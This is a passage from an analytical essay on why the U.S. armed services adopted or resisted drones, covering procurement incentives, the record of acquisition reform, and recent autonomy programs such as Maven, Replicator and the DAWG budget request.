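Yet some of the drones' most effective supporters were fighter pilots. Lieutenant General David Deptula, who had flown the F-15, became head of Air Force intelligence and reconnaissance in 2006. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Expert Commentary* credits him with making drones a permanent part of the service despite opposition from other fighter pilots. He began by taking the drone programs from the headquarters operations staff. He evidently believed in the machines, but taking over the programs also enlarged his office,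 so mission need and organizational growth both favored the move.

### Gates and the Air Force

In 2008 Gates, by then defense secretary, complained publicly that the Air Force was not sending enough drones to the wars. That June he dismissed its civilian secretary and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley. The press gave the poor management of nuclear weapons as the main reason and the shortage of drones as another.

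Moseley had earlier used armed Predators aggressively in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to Inside Unmanned Systems, so he was not simply opposed to drones. Springer, an Air Force officer who had commanded a maintenance squadron at Creech, thinks Air Force leaders accepted drones until they believed that adding more would take people and money from other missions instead of helping the service grow.

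Under its new leaders, the Air Force expanded its use of drones quickly. Around 2010, the magazine site HistoryNet reported that the Air Force was flying more than 40 drone patrols and would fly 65 by 2012. It planned to double its drone fleet to more than 200 aircraft and would probably triple its drone crews to over 1,500, making them its largest group of aviators. For the first time, it was about to train more crews for drones than for fighters or bombers. Drones did not reduce the number of people the Air Force needed for flying, so fear of a smaller staff does not explain its earlier reluctance.

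Springer concludes that civilian intervention did more than rivalry to change the services, which seems to contradict DeVore. The two may be describing different stages. In the 1980s a politician could hardly tell whether an experimental drone would ever be useful. By 2008 Gates could see, without technical expertise, that field commanders wanted more of an aircraft that already worked. His threat was also more direct than a rival's, because he could dismiss a general who refused.

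Grant (2020), in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, is more doubtful about civilian power. He asked why the services had not adopted their most capable drones, although they had the money, the technology and a military need. He compared ten Air Force and Navy programs, from the simple Pioneer to stealthy combat aircraft such as the X-45 and X-47. The services tended to adopt a drone if it solved a military problem that their existing equipment did not and had steady funding. Beliefs and culture influenced adoption but did not determine it alone. Grant observes that after the dismissals of 2008, the services bought many more drones, but mostly simple ones.

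Grant's comparison is stronger evidence than the history of a single program because it includes drones that failed. But steady funding is a doubtful explanation for adoption, since the services help decide which programs get it. Admirals who dislike a drone can request money for it one year and cut it the next. The Navy also held back a well-funded drone program despite clear instructions from the defense secretary and Congress. Over about five years, it changed the planned aircraft from a stealthy carrier-based strike drone to a surveillance drone, and finally to a tanker that refuels other aircraft. A tanker may well have been what the fleet needed most, but it was also the version that left pilots in charge of combat.

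In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald give beliefs a larger role in explaining the American drone arsenal. They argue that the services' identities, faith in technological revolutions and a wish to avoid casualties all shaped what the Pentagon bought, leaving it with drones poorly suited to a war like Ukraine's. In a 2026 review, Robert Coventry objects that they almost ignore the CIA. This is a serious omission because the CIA adopted the Gnat drone without the traditions of an air force, so its experience offers a way to test how much those traditions mattered.

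### The Army's own Predator

The Army bought its own variant of Predator, unofficially named Sky Warrior at first and later known as Gray Eagle. Critics called this wasteful duplication. Army crews deployed with their units, so local commanders controlled the drones and did not have to ask the Air Force for coverage. Springer compared the two fleets across various possible wars and judged them equally effective overall, although he thought the Air Force's system had more potential.

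He traces the Army's success to Donald Rumsfeld, Gates's predecessor, who wanted smaller ground units. As part of that change, the Army transferred its drones to the aviation branch, which knew how to maintain aircraft and had the influence to argue for them. Amber had lacked such support in the Navy. A service may not adopt even a useful machine until a group stands to gain from it, so self-interest and mission need can work together.

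Mission need could justify the second fleet, because ground commanders still wanted more surveillance than the two services could provide. It does not explain as well why the Army refused to fly its drones the way the Air Force did. An article in War on the Rocks argued that the Army could get much more coverage from its existing aircraft and people, at very little cost, by letting some Gray Eagle crews work remotely. One reason the Army refused was that soldiers take pride in deploying to war. Another, which officials often left unsaid, was the fear that the Army would lose its drones to the Air Force if it operated them the same way.

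The Army probably refused the proposed arrangement mainly to protect its independence, since it gave up extra flying hours to keep control of its fleet. It also had some reasonable objections to remote flying. Springer notes that the Air Force's network had vulnerable points and that its pilots could seem distant from the troops they supported. But some crews would still have deployed under the arrangement, so these objections do not fully explain the refusal.

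### Did private interests drive the expansion?

The economist Abigail Hall thinks scholars have been too ready to assume that drone policy serves the public. She works in public choice, the branch of economics that studies officials and politicians as people with private interests. Niskanen's theory belongs to the same branch. In *Drones* (2015), Hall identified what would have to be true if policymakers set their private motives aside, and found that the evidence generally did not fit and sometimes directly contradicted it. Hall and Coyne's *The political economy of drones* (2014) traces how the relationship between the military and drone makers began and expanded. Hall's dissertation, *The Political Economy of Drones* (2015), argues more broadly that the incentives of private and public actors shaped both the technology and the policy.

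The resistance DeVore describes is evidence against the simplest version of this argument, that the armed services pushed for drones in order to grow. The Air Force let its drone programs lapse in the 1970s and later asked for fewer Predators than Congress would pay for. Companies and legislators are more likely to have pushed for drones. General Atomics kept the Gnat going when the Pentagon had no use for it, and Congress added money that the Air Force had not requested.

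Even this evidence is ambiguous, because Congress may have added the money after hearing from contractors or because it saw a need that the Air Force was neglecting. The CIA's first contract with General Atomics does not look like the result of an established lobby, because when Woolsey telephoned Linden Blue, one of the company's owners, Blue thought the call was a prank.

Public choice theory can also explain the resistance to drones, since pilots have a private interest in keeping crewed aircraft. But if private interests explain both the resistance and the expansion, economists need a way to predict whose interests will prevail. Pilots' interests prevailed for most of the 1980s and 1990s, then lost ground after 2001. The most obvious change was the urgent demand for surveillance in two wars, although the wars also brought bigger budgets and more business for contractors.

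Hall's standard for serving the public interest is also very hard to meet, since few policymakers ignore their own interests completely. Finding private motives in drone policy therefore does not show how much those motives affected what the services bought. Her case would be strongest where politicians made a service keep a drone that it wanted to retire, as the appropriations committees did with Global Hawk. Predator is weaker evidence because the Air Force retired it in 2018 but kept the larger Reaper, from the same company, and either the contractor's influence or military usefulness could explain that choice.

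### When organizations have to change

A service may adopt a machine slowly even if nobody is protecting a career. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, developed adoption-capacity theory, which Steckler applies to AI. According to the theory, the speed of adoption depends on both money and how much an organization must change to use the technology at scale. A new fighter can cost far more than a drone and still be easier to adopt, because it fits the existing squadrons, training and careers. For Predator, the Air Force needed pilots who flew combat missions from a desk in Nevada, new ways to train them, and new ways to take requests from troops overseas.

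Horowitz's theory explains why adding money for Predators was not enough. It overlaps with explanations based on self-interest, since changing an organization often means deciding who will lose rank or influence. Unlike them, it implies that a service with adoption problems should improve as it learns, provided its leaders want the new system to work.

The Army's experience with Apache attack helicopters shows what happens when a service buys a machine without making the changes needed to use it well. When drones and Apaches worked together successfully in Iraq in 2006, they belonged to Task Force ODIN, which experimented constantly, kept upgrading its equipment, and assigned aircraft according to what each mission needed. The drones could watch an area continuously and relay radio messages beyond the horizon, which helicopters and ground troops could not do.

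In 2014 the Army began a program that again paired drones with Apache helicopters, but without the earlier experimentation. The Army was retiring an old scout helicopter and wanted a stopgap. It chose the Shadow, a drone it already owned, partly because the manufacturer had designed the Shadow to work with the Apache. The Shadow was to find and mark targets for the Apache to attack. An officer in the first squadron to deploy with this pairing said the unit was giving Shadow operators a "gun pilot mentality".

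The Shadow worked poorly with Apache helicopters. It took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Faulty connections to the drone also added work for helicopter crews who already had too much to do. A former operator told Steckler that infantry units had considered the Shadow a "valued asset", while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Moving drones to the aviation branch had helped the Army adopt the Gray Eagle, but it made the Shadow less useful.

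Mission need explains why the Army tried the idea, given the results from Iraq and the loss of its scout helicopters, but not why it continued for years after units had begun leaving their Shadows at home. Units left them behind because better reconnaissance aircraft were already available in the war zone. The program took hundreds of millions of dollars and millions of work hours, and junior leaders had no good way to tell their superiors that the pairing had failed.

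The desire to grow explains the Army's persistence only a little better. Army aviation did not want as many drones as possible, since its commanding general argued in 2016 that more of them would take resources from crewed aircraft. It accepted the Shadow because the drone helped Apache crews do their existing job. Inertia can explain why the Army was slow both to let drones change aviation and to give up a drone that had failed.

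The Navy did give up on a disappointing drone, an unmanned helicopter called Fire Scout. In 2012 it signed a $262 million contract to develop a new version, which commanders had urgently requested. The new aircraft flew within about a year, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to retire it. Both services took years to stop, but the Navy's drone had crashed, and a crash is much harder to omit from a report than a unit's decision not to take its Shadow with it.

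## Defense procurement incentives and the record of reform

A service that no longer wants a machine may be unable to drop it, because contractors and legislators often want it to continue. The Pentagon has spent more than sixty years trying to change the incentives of everyone who helps to buy weapons, so researchers can compare costs before and after a reform across hundreds of programs instead of relying on a few famous ones. Cost records cannot show whether a service needed a weapon, but they do show how realistic its price was when officials approved it. A sponsor needs to know that price to decide sensibly whether to do without the weapon.

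### Buying in

Programs often win approval with a cost estimate that is too low, a practice called buying in. Suppose a drone program will really cost $10 billion, and Congress thinks the drones are worth $8 billion. The contractor bids $7 billion, expecting to make up the difference later, and the service accepts the bid because its program has to compete with others for money. A few years later, the government has spent $4 billion and learns that finishing will cost another $6 billion. Congress would have refused to pay $10 billion at the start, but it now continues the program because the remaining $6 billion will buy drones worth $8 billion, while canceling would leave it with nothing to show for the $4 billion already spent.

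The contract often protects the company too. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government covers the contractor's costs and so bears most of the risk of an overrun. Reilly (2024), in *The Political Economy of Rising Defense Costs*, calculates that the Pentagon committed an average of $95.7 billion a year through such contracts from 2001 to 2020. Their use can be justified because nobody can predict exactly what a new system will cost to develop.

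Estimates can come out low without anyone lying. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), which the Pentagon's own acquisition university publishes, warned that tight budgets and schedules encourage overly optimistic projections because these help secure funding. An engineer who believes in a drone will also tend to believe an optimistic estimate for it.

Short postings make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Officers who manage programs usually move on after a few years, but the average major program now takes more than 12 years to deliver its first usable capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. With three-year postings, such a program would have at least four managers, and the first would have left long before the true cost emerged.

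GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) explains that officials also hurry to award large development contracts so that they don't lose the money to another program, and that they often measure success by the money spent. The Army acquired nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets, in two versions, that did not meet soldiers' needs. The headsets are going into storage, though testers may use some. The Pentagon's inspector general had found in 2022 that the program's officials had no basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing the headset in battle.

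### Quality before quantity

Critics have long complained that the armed forces buy a few superb weapons when a larger number of adequate ones would serve them better. In *Quality vs. Quantity in Military Procurement* (1990), the economist William Rogerson proposed that this happens because the service largely settles a weapon's quality during development, before Congress decides how many to buy.

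Suppose a service can develop a basic drone that costs $50 million or an advanced one that costs $80 million. Congress would buy 100 of the basic drones for $5 billion. If only the advanced drone were available, Congress would cut the order to 80 and spend $6.4 billion. A service that thinks 80 advanced drones make a stronger force than 100 basic ones will develop the advanced version, whether or not the improvement is worth the extra $1.4 billion. If the service had a fixed $5 billion to spend, it could buy only 62 advanced drones and might well prefer the basic ones.

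Even if the service in this example cares only about winning wars and not about its budget, it chooses too much quality because it does not bear the full cost. Sincere belief in a mission need can therefore produce the bigger budget that the growth explanation predicts.

The plan fails if Congress cuts the order too far. The Stimson Center's *Welcome to the Defense Death Spiral* gives examples: the military got 21 B-2 bombers instead of 132, 187 F-22 fighters instead of 750, and three Zumwalt-class destroyers instead of 32. The end of the Cold War contributed heavily to the first two cuts. Still, services that lost three quarters or more of their planned orders can hardly have gained from making each weapon so expensive, and they might have learned from it. Rogerson's argument implies that a service will prefer developing a sophisticated drone to ordering thousands of simple ones, even where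 quantity matters most, as in Ukraine.

### How contractors, legislators and program offices gain together

Reilly, who works in public choice economics like Abigail Hall, uses Matthew Kambrod's insider's guide to defense lobbying to explain how programs get funded. Each service has approved more requirements than its budget can cover. A company's lobbyist looks for an unfunded requirement the company could meet, then works with the service and sympathetic legislators to get it into the final budget. The company wins a contract, the legislators can announce jobs, and the program office has more to manage. Taxpayers cover the cost, but each pays so little that hardly anyone has a reason to object.

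In this account, the lobbyist promotes an item that the service already wanted but had ranked below other things. The item now gets money ahead of those higher priorities, and an official can truthfully say that the military asked for it.

Reilly's statistics are less persuasive than this account of lobbying. Relative to prices in general, defense was about 1.3 times as expensive in 2020 as in 1947. Reilly blames political incentives, but economists who studied Norway found that the relative cost of defense there mostly followed productivity in manufacturing. That fits Cullis and Jones's explanation of why public services become relatively expensive. Reilly also finds that the Pentagon committed an average of $414,000 on contracts awarded without competition and $107,000 on competitive ones. Weak competition may explain some of that gap, but some may also arise because expensive products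 such as submarines have fewer possible suppliers than cheap ones such as bolts.

The Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship intended for coastal waters, is stronger evidence. On the Freedom-class version, the engines failed, and their noise kept crews from using the sonar properly. Admirals wanted to retire the ships. Members of Congress whose districts had maintenance jobs at stake amended the defense authorization bill to protect the ships, and contractors and trade associations lobbied to keep them in service. Steckler notes that both parties had defended the program for years to save thousands of manufacturing jobs. If the Navy had only wanted to grow, it would have welcomed ships that Congress insisted on funding.

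The Air Force has long tried to retire the Global Hawk drone. In 2012 it proposed retiring one version and continuing to fly the crewed U-2 spy plane, which it said was cheaper to operate. Congress refused, and two years later the Air Force proposed retiring the U-2 instead. More recently, the appropriations committees have blocked the Global Hawk's retirement because they were not satisfied with the Air Force's plans for a replacement.

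Legislators had good reason to doubt the Air Force's judgment. The service had changed its mind about the same two aircraft within two years, and it would have bought far fewer Predators if Congress had always deferred to it. Congressional pressure can correct a service's prejudice against drones, but it can also keep an outdated drone flying. In both cases, the service's restraint alone is not enough to end a program.

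Congress has limited its own interference with military base closures. It had blocked them so effectively that none began between early 1979 and 1985. Since 1988, an independent commission has reviewed proposed closures in occasional rounds, and politicians must accept or reject each list as a whole. The procedure has closed about 350 sites, though politicians influence who sits on the commission and Congress has resisted further rounds. Weapons programs have no comparable procedure, and contractors can spread the work widely enough to make such a procedure unpopular. Parts of the F-35 fighter, for example, are made in 45 states.

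Newer companies are learning the same methods. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) traces the growth of two of them, Anduril and the data analytics company Palantir. The report was written for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for stricter oversight. Palantir's annual defense revenue rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, and Anduril's rose from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025. Anduril is based in California but has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and announced plans for others in Ohio and Rhode Island.

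Both companies are still small beside Lockheed Martin, which earned $76 billion from defense contracts in 2025. But Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying that year, about 49 cents for every $100 of defense revenue, while Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million, less than 2 cents per $100. Some of Palantir's lobbying presumably concerned its work for civilian agencies, so the gap in defense lobbying is probably narrower.

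People also move between these companies and the government. A former Anduril senior director became under secretary of the Army in September 2025, with responsibility for its acquisition strategy. He promised to stay out of most matters affecting the company's finances and to give up his remaining stock. Palantir's chief technology officer and three executives from other technology companies joined the Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels to advise on AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts, but advice to use more AI would still help their employers. It might also be good advice, since few career officers know the technology as well as these executives do.

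### Sixty years of reform

Every administration since the Second World War has tried to reform defense acquisition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform*. J. Ronald Fox wrote a history of these efforts for the Army, *Defense Acquisition Reform, 1960–2009: An Elusive Goal* (2011). Steckler quotes Fox's observation that study after study reached the same findings and made similar recommendations, which led to "only minor improvements".

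David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, led two of the best-known reforms. He introduced the first in 1969 as deputy defense secretary and chaired the commission behind the second in 1986. President Reagan set up the Packard Commission partly because of what its report, *A Formula for Action* (1986), called "horror stories" about overpriced spare parts, poor testing and cost overruns. The report recommended simpler procedures, more testing and prototypes, better planning and a change of culture.

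Christensen, Searle and Vickery (1999), in *The Impact of the Packard Commission's Recommendations on Reducing Cost Overruns*, tested whether the 1986 recommendations had worked. They took 269 defense contracts that ended between 1988 and 1995 and compared those completed before the end of 1991, when most of the changes were in place, with those completed afterward. They measured how far each contract's final cost exceeded its final budget:

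| Contracts | Number | Average overrun before | Average overrun after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 269 | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Development | 81 | 4.1% | 15.3% |
| Production | 188 | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| Air Force | 113 | 2.8% | 12.7% |
| Navy | 134 | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Army | 22 | 8.1% | 17.0% |

Overruns grew overall, and the increases for development and Air Force contracts are too large to dismiss as chance. The overall increase is less certain. Christensen and his co-authors got a p-value of 0.055 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it, putting it above their own 10 percent limit. They had no comparison group and did not adjust for political or economic events. Many contracts that ended in 1992 or 1993 must have begun before the reforms took effect. The study is therefore fair evidence that the reforms did not quickly reduce overruns, but not that they increased them.

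Christensen and his co-authors measure overruns against a contract's final budget because program managers have some control over that measure, but it misses much of the effect of buying in. Suppose the original budget is $100 million, officials later raise it to $130 million, and the work costs $137 million. The cost has grown by 37 percent, but the measured overrun is only about 5 percent. To find out whether the sponsor knew what it was agreeing to, one has to compare the cost with the original estimate.

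David McNicol, an economist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, studied cost growth in major programs approved from fiscal 1965 to fiscal 2009. In *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2018), he compared the cost per unit, including development, in each program's official baseline with the final figure. He adjusted for inflation and for changes in the number of units, since a smaller order makes each unit more expensive.

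McNicol found that Packard's first reform had worked. Unit costs grew by an average of 74 percent in programs approved in the late 1960s, and by 37 percent in those approved during the decade after 1969. The main change was that far fewer programs had extremely high cost growth. He found no further measurable improvement from the many policy changes made between 1980 and 2009.

Before 1969, the Pentagon favored contracts in which a company promised a fixed price for development, production and often some maintenance before developing the weapon. Packard banned these contracts and created a council to review each program at fixed points. He also wanted the services to "fly before you buy", or show that risky technologies worked before starting full-scale development. Packard changed what a service had to show to get funding, while later reformers mostly promised to streamline procedures, delegate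 authority and change the culture.

This result calls for caution because McNicol had only 16 programs from the 1960s. He was also assessing a kind of oversight he had taken part in during his 14 years as a deputy director of the Pentagon office that analyzed programs. An earlier RAND study of 197 programs found that cost growth had stayed around 20 percent for thirty years. The RAND researchers thought the apparent benefit of the 1969 reforms disappeared once they adjusted for how long programs lasted. McNicol adjusted for both program length and the availability of money, and still found a benefit.

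The funding climate also made a large difference. In *Have Changes in Acquisition Policy Influenced Cost Growth* (2018), McNicol compared programs approved when money was tight with those approved when it was plentiful. Unit costs grew about twice as much in the tight-money programs in the first of two budget cycles, and nearly ten times as much in the second. An earlier study from his institute also found higher cost growth when money was scarce. Breaking Defense reported that Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, cited that study to Congress.

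Tight budgets give the services a stronger reason to make their programs look cheap. But programs that began and ended in lean years had fairly low cost growth. The big increases came in programs that were approved in lean years and lasted into a period of generous budgets. Their managers may have used the new money to correct estimates that were always too low, or to add features.

McNicol used Pentagon data to estimate how much different causes contributed to cost growth in 45 programs approved between fiscal 1987 and fiscal 2002, when money was tight. Unit costs in these programs grew by an average of 37 percent. He attributes about 12 percentage points to later decisions to buy more capability, no more than about 4 to bad management and outside events, and about 21 to unrealistic assumptions in the original baseline. The 21 points include honest mistakes, so they are an upper limit on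 how much deliberate buying in contributed.

Low estimates may waste less money than these figures suggest. If the Pentagon was going to buy the expensive version anyway, a better estimate would have revealed the cost sooner without reducing it much. McNicol accepts part of this argument but notes that finding the missing money disrupts other programs. The argument also holds only if the sponsor would have approved the weapon at its true price. Sponsors would have rejected some weapons at that price, so the country got them only because the estimates were low.

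Defense budgets are now at record levels, so if McNicol's pattern holds, new drone programs should be starting with relatively realistic estimates. Older programs have a chance to expand. But many of the new programs use faster procedures that McNicol's data do not cover, and their estimates will be tested only when budgets tighten.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The latest reforms aim mainly at speed. In 2025 the Pentagon abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), its formal process for approving requirements. It also replaced its program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, who each control a group of related programs. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the defense secretary to ensure that the acquisition system delivers capabilities quickly and cost-effectively. The act also calls for officials to give priority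 to a system's users and test ideas with them directly, and it encourages competition and buying commercial products.

The case for speed is strong. The Army took twelve years to replace its physical fitness test, while AI changes within weeks. In war, slow procedures leave soldiers using older equipment while they wait. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for a low-cost attack drone in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later. GAO, itself an oversight agency, also warns that when officials fix requirements years in advance, the weapons may already be obsolete when they are delivered.

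Written requirements never restrained the services well, partly because the services had so much influence over them. The Army built the Jupiter missile with twice the range its own requirement called for, and the Air Force may have set the accuracy standard for intercontinental missiles too high in order to protect its bombers. Direct tests with users could be a better check, and might have ended the Army's pairing of Shadow drones with Apache helicopters years earlier.

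Still, a requirement lets outsiders compare a purchase with the stated need. Because the Army had said how far its missile needed to fly, critics could see that Jupiter's range well exceeded that distance. If a service can buy a drone first and describe the need afterward, almost any drone will meet it. Users' requests are an imperfect substitute for requirements, because users rarely have to give anything up to fund them. Steckler, who favors faster adoption, calls JCIDS slow but clarifying, and worries that without minimum standards neither companies nor buyers will know what to aim for.

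Portfolio executives could make it easier to stop a failing program. A manager with only one drone program has nothing left to run if it ends, but an executive who can move the money to a better drone loses very little, much as DARPA lost little when it gave up its land vehicle. This would work only if Congress allowed such transfers. Central control also has a poor precedent in the F-35 program, which a single office has run for three services since 2001 and which has had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

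The early evidence on faster procedures is mixed. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a route for programs meant to produce a working prototype or begin fielding within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Eight of those 18 are still on the route, and seven of them still have immature technologies. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, began with mature technology and reached full production within five years. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation that programs either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, which is close to the rule Packard introduced in 1969.

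The Pentagon has also expanded its use of "other transaction" agreements. Congress first allowed these flexible contracts in 1989 to attract organizations that did not normally work for the military. Spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. They attract newcomers, but most of the money has gone to large traditional contractors. The agreements are exempt from many of the usual rules on competition and from the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, which requires companies to certify their cost data when there is too little competition to keep prices down.

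Congress has weakened that act for ordinary contracts too. In 1962 it applied to contracts above $100,000, and since 2025 it has applied only to those above $10 million. Inflation alone would have raised the threshold to about $1 million. Sellers of "commercial" products are exempt, and the Pentagon has treated Palantir's Maven software and some of Anduril's underwater drones as commercial. Toh and Ayoub object that military versions have features no ordinary customer buys, which leaves officials with few prices to compare. Certified data take time to prepare and can discourage small companies from bidding, but without them a sponsor loses some of its best protection against the hidden costs that, in Niskanen's theory, let agencies build up slack.

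Susanna Blume (2026), a former director of the Pentagon's cost assessment office, wants a pause in reform so that the people who buy weapons can do their jobs. She has a point, because constant change also makes it hard to learn which reforms work. It will be years before anyone can judge the new rules by final costs. GAO reports that the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on 104 of its most expensive programs. Costs rose over the past year in 46 of the 72 major programs with available figures.

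The Pentagon has shown that it can stop large programs. The Army canceled the M-10 Booker, a light armored vehicle, after more than seven years of development. In November 2025 the Navy cut its planned fleet of Constellation-class frigates from 20 ships to two after years of design problems. The Navy plans to spend $2 billion to find other work for the shipyard and to train and keep its workers. Such spending may be necessary to make a cut like this acceptable.

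## The Pentagon's autonomy programs since 2017

In the months after the Navy cut its frigates, the Pentagon asked Congress for more drone funding than ever before. Its autonomy programs are a good test of whether agencies buy technology to meet mission needs or to grow, because Congress has not yet settled the funding and nobody can infer their motives from the outcome. However, much of the evidence comes from officials who were requesting the money at the time.

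### Project Maven

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up a small team to apply machine learning to drone video. The drones the Air Force had bought for Iraq and Afghanistan were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google did some of the early work but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after its employees protested. Palantir later became the main contractor. Maven now shows drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one screen and suggests targets.

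The best-known evidence in Maven's favor is that the number of targets processed in a day rose from under 100 to 5,000. This figure measures activity, since a target counts as processed once staff have dealt with it, even if it was a farm truck rather than a missile launcher, or destroying it would not have helped. The number goes up if Maven finds more real targets, but also if it flags more false ones.

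Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. The software has presumably improved a great deal since then, but the daily count of targets doesn't measure its accuracy. Officers still approve the targets, which is a safeguard only if they have time to examine them. A team of 20 working twelve-hour shifts would have less than three minutes for each of 5,000 targets.

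In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that the corps, using Maven, could roughly match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of 2,000. This comes much closer to measuring a result because it compares the new and old methods on the same job, although the new figure comes from exercises and the old one from a real war. It also fits mission need better than bureaucratic growth as a motive for adopting Maven. An Army that only wanted to grow would have little reason to advertise that a hundredth of the staff could do the work, unless it already had other uses for the rest.

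### Replicator

While Maven made existing staff faster, Replicator was supposed to give the armed forces a large number of new machines. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced it in August 2023 and promised thousands of "attritable" drones, or drones cheap enough to lose, by August 2025. They were meant to help offset China's advantage in numbers. Replicator had no budget line of its own and drew on money in other accounts. The Pentagon requested $500 million for it in fiscal 2025, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site.

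The deadline passed without any public results. A Washington Times review, which DroneXL (2026) cites, concluded that the program had probably fielded hundreds of drones by then, not thousands. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret. Defense One (2026) says the program was "limping along" by 2025, with critics in Congress, no permanent home and no consistent funding.

A program without its own money is a fair test of how much the services want the machines, because they have to give something up to get them. By that standard, they did not want Replicator's drones very much. Inertia could explain this, and so could the services' interest in growth, since Replicator brought none of them a bigger budget or a new command. They may also have doubted that the drones would do the job. That doubt would be reasonable, because a small drone that works well over Ukraine's trenches may lack the range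 to be useful in the Pacific.

### The $54.6 billion request

In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and gave its portfolio to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of Special Operations Command. The group works with special operations troops who test drones and tell manufacturers what to change. At a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator said the DAWG would lead work on larger one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. A separate effort, Drone Dominance, covers small drones that a pilot steers using the drone's camera.

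The DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. This is apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion, or 98 percent, depends on a reconciliation bill, which is separate from the yearly spending bills and can pass the Senate by simple majority. The Congressional Research Service describes this split and how three of the four defense committees handled it. The fourth, the Senate Appropriations Committee, published its bill in November.

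| | Regular budget | Reconciliation bill |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request | $1.0 billion | $53.6 billion |
| House and Senate armed services committees | $1.0 billion | Not in their bills |
| House appropriators | $1.0 billion | Not in their bill |
| Senate appropriators | $3 billion added | Not in their bill |

The group would grow more slowly than the headline increase suggests. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that spending the money could take up to five years. Spread evenly over five years, the money would come to nearly $11 billion a year, still 47 times the group's 2026 budget.

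How much of the money is new is harder to work out. The same official said that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight and covers "all unmanned efforts", so some of it may be existing spending under a new label. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. Even if all of that had moved into the DAWG, about $41 billion of the new request, or three quarters, would be an increase. A good deal of it did not move, since the Congressional Research Service lists about $5.8 billion for larger uncrewed aircraft, including Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's tanker drone, separately from the DAWG.

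A larger baseline gives a lower estimate of the new money. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the whole request for drones and counter-drone systems, more than $74 billion, as triple the 2026 amount, which implies that the Pentagon had about $25 billion for them in 2026. Even if all $25 billion had gone into the DAWG, a little over half of the DAWG's request would still be new. Most of the money is new by either estimate, so gathering old programs under one office explains only part of the increase.

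It is less clear what the money would buy, because officials' descriptions are hard to reconcile. All $54.6 billion is research and development money, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, said research funding suited technology that changes within weeks. Yet Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the drone and counter-drone money was all going into "existing systems and technologies", and the official who spoke to Task & Purpose listed procurement, operations, training and sustainment. A legislator who approves research money for drones, unlike one who approves a purchase of 15 tanker aircraft, does not know what to count afterward.

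Todd Harrison, a budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, said in April that he would first look for a better description of how the DAWG would spend the money. He later said that officials did not seem to "have a complete plan" for the sum requested for defense as a whole. *Trump 1 and half Trillion Defense Plan Draws Rare Republican Pushback*, which quotes him, found "scant justification" for the DAWG's share.

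Hurst gave three reasons for relying on a reconciliation bill: the Pentagon would have more freedom over when to commit the funds, it was a one-time increase, and the technology was changing quickly. Senate appropriators were not persuaded. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies invest in new factories only when they expect steady orders. It adds that the Pentagon had committed just half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. If Replicator suffered from inconsistent funding, the new plan repeats that mistake on a much larger scale, although it gives Replicator's successor an organizational home.

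The 2025 law also came without the usual explanatory report tying each sum to a budget account. Money that is hard for the sponsor to trace can turn into slack, but it also lets an honest program manager drop a bad drone and buy a better one.

Even so, the request is weak evidence of what the DAWG wanted. Pentagon leaders and the White House set the number in a year when the president was seeking $1.5 trillion for defense. Superiors can offer a small office a large sum because they need somewhere to put the money. Bargaining may also have played a part. Officials who expect Congress to rescue popular programs can put those programs in the uncertain bill and keep the regular budget for things that Congress might refuse.

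If that was the plan, it worked for missiles and fighters but hardly at all for drones. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into their regular bill. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, that sum included $5.7 billion for the F-35, almost twice what they added for the DAWG.

### What the battlefields show

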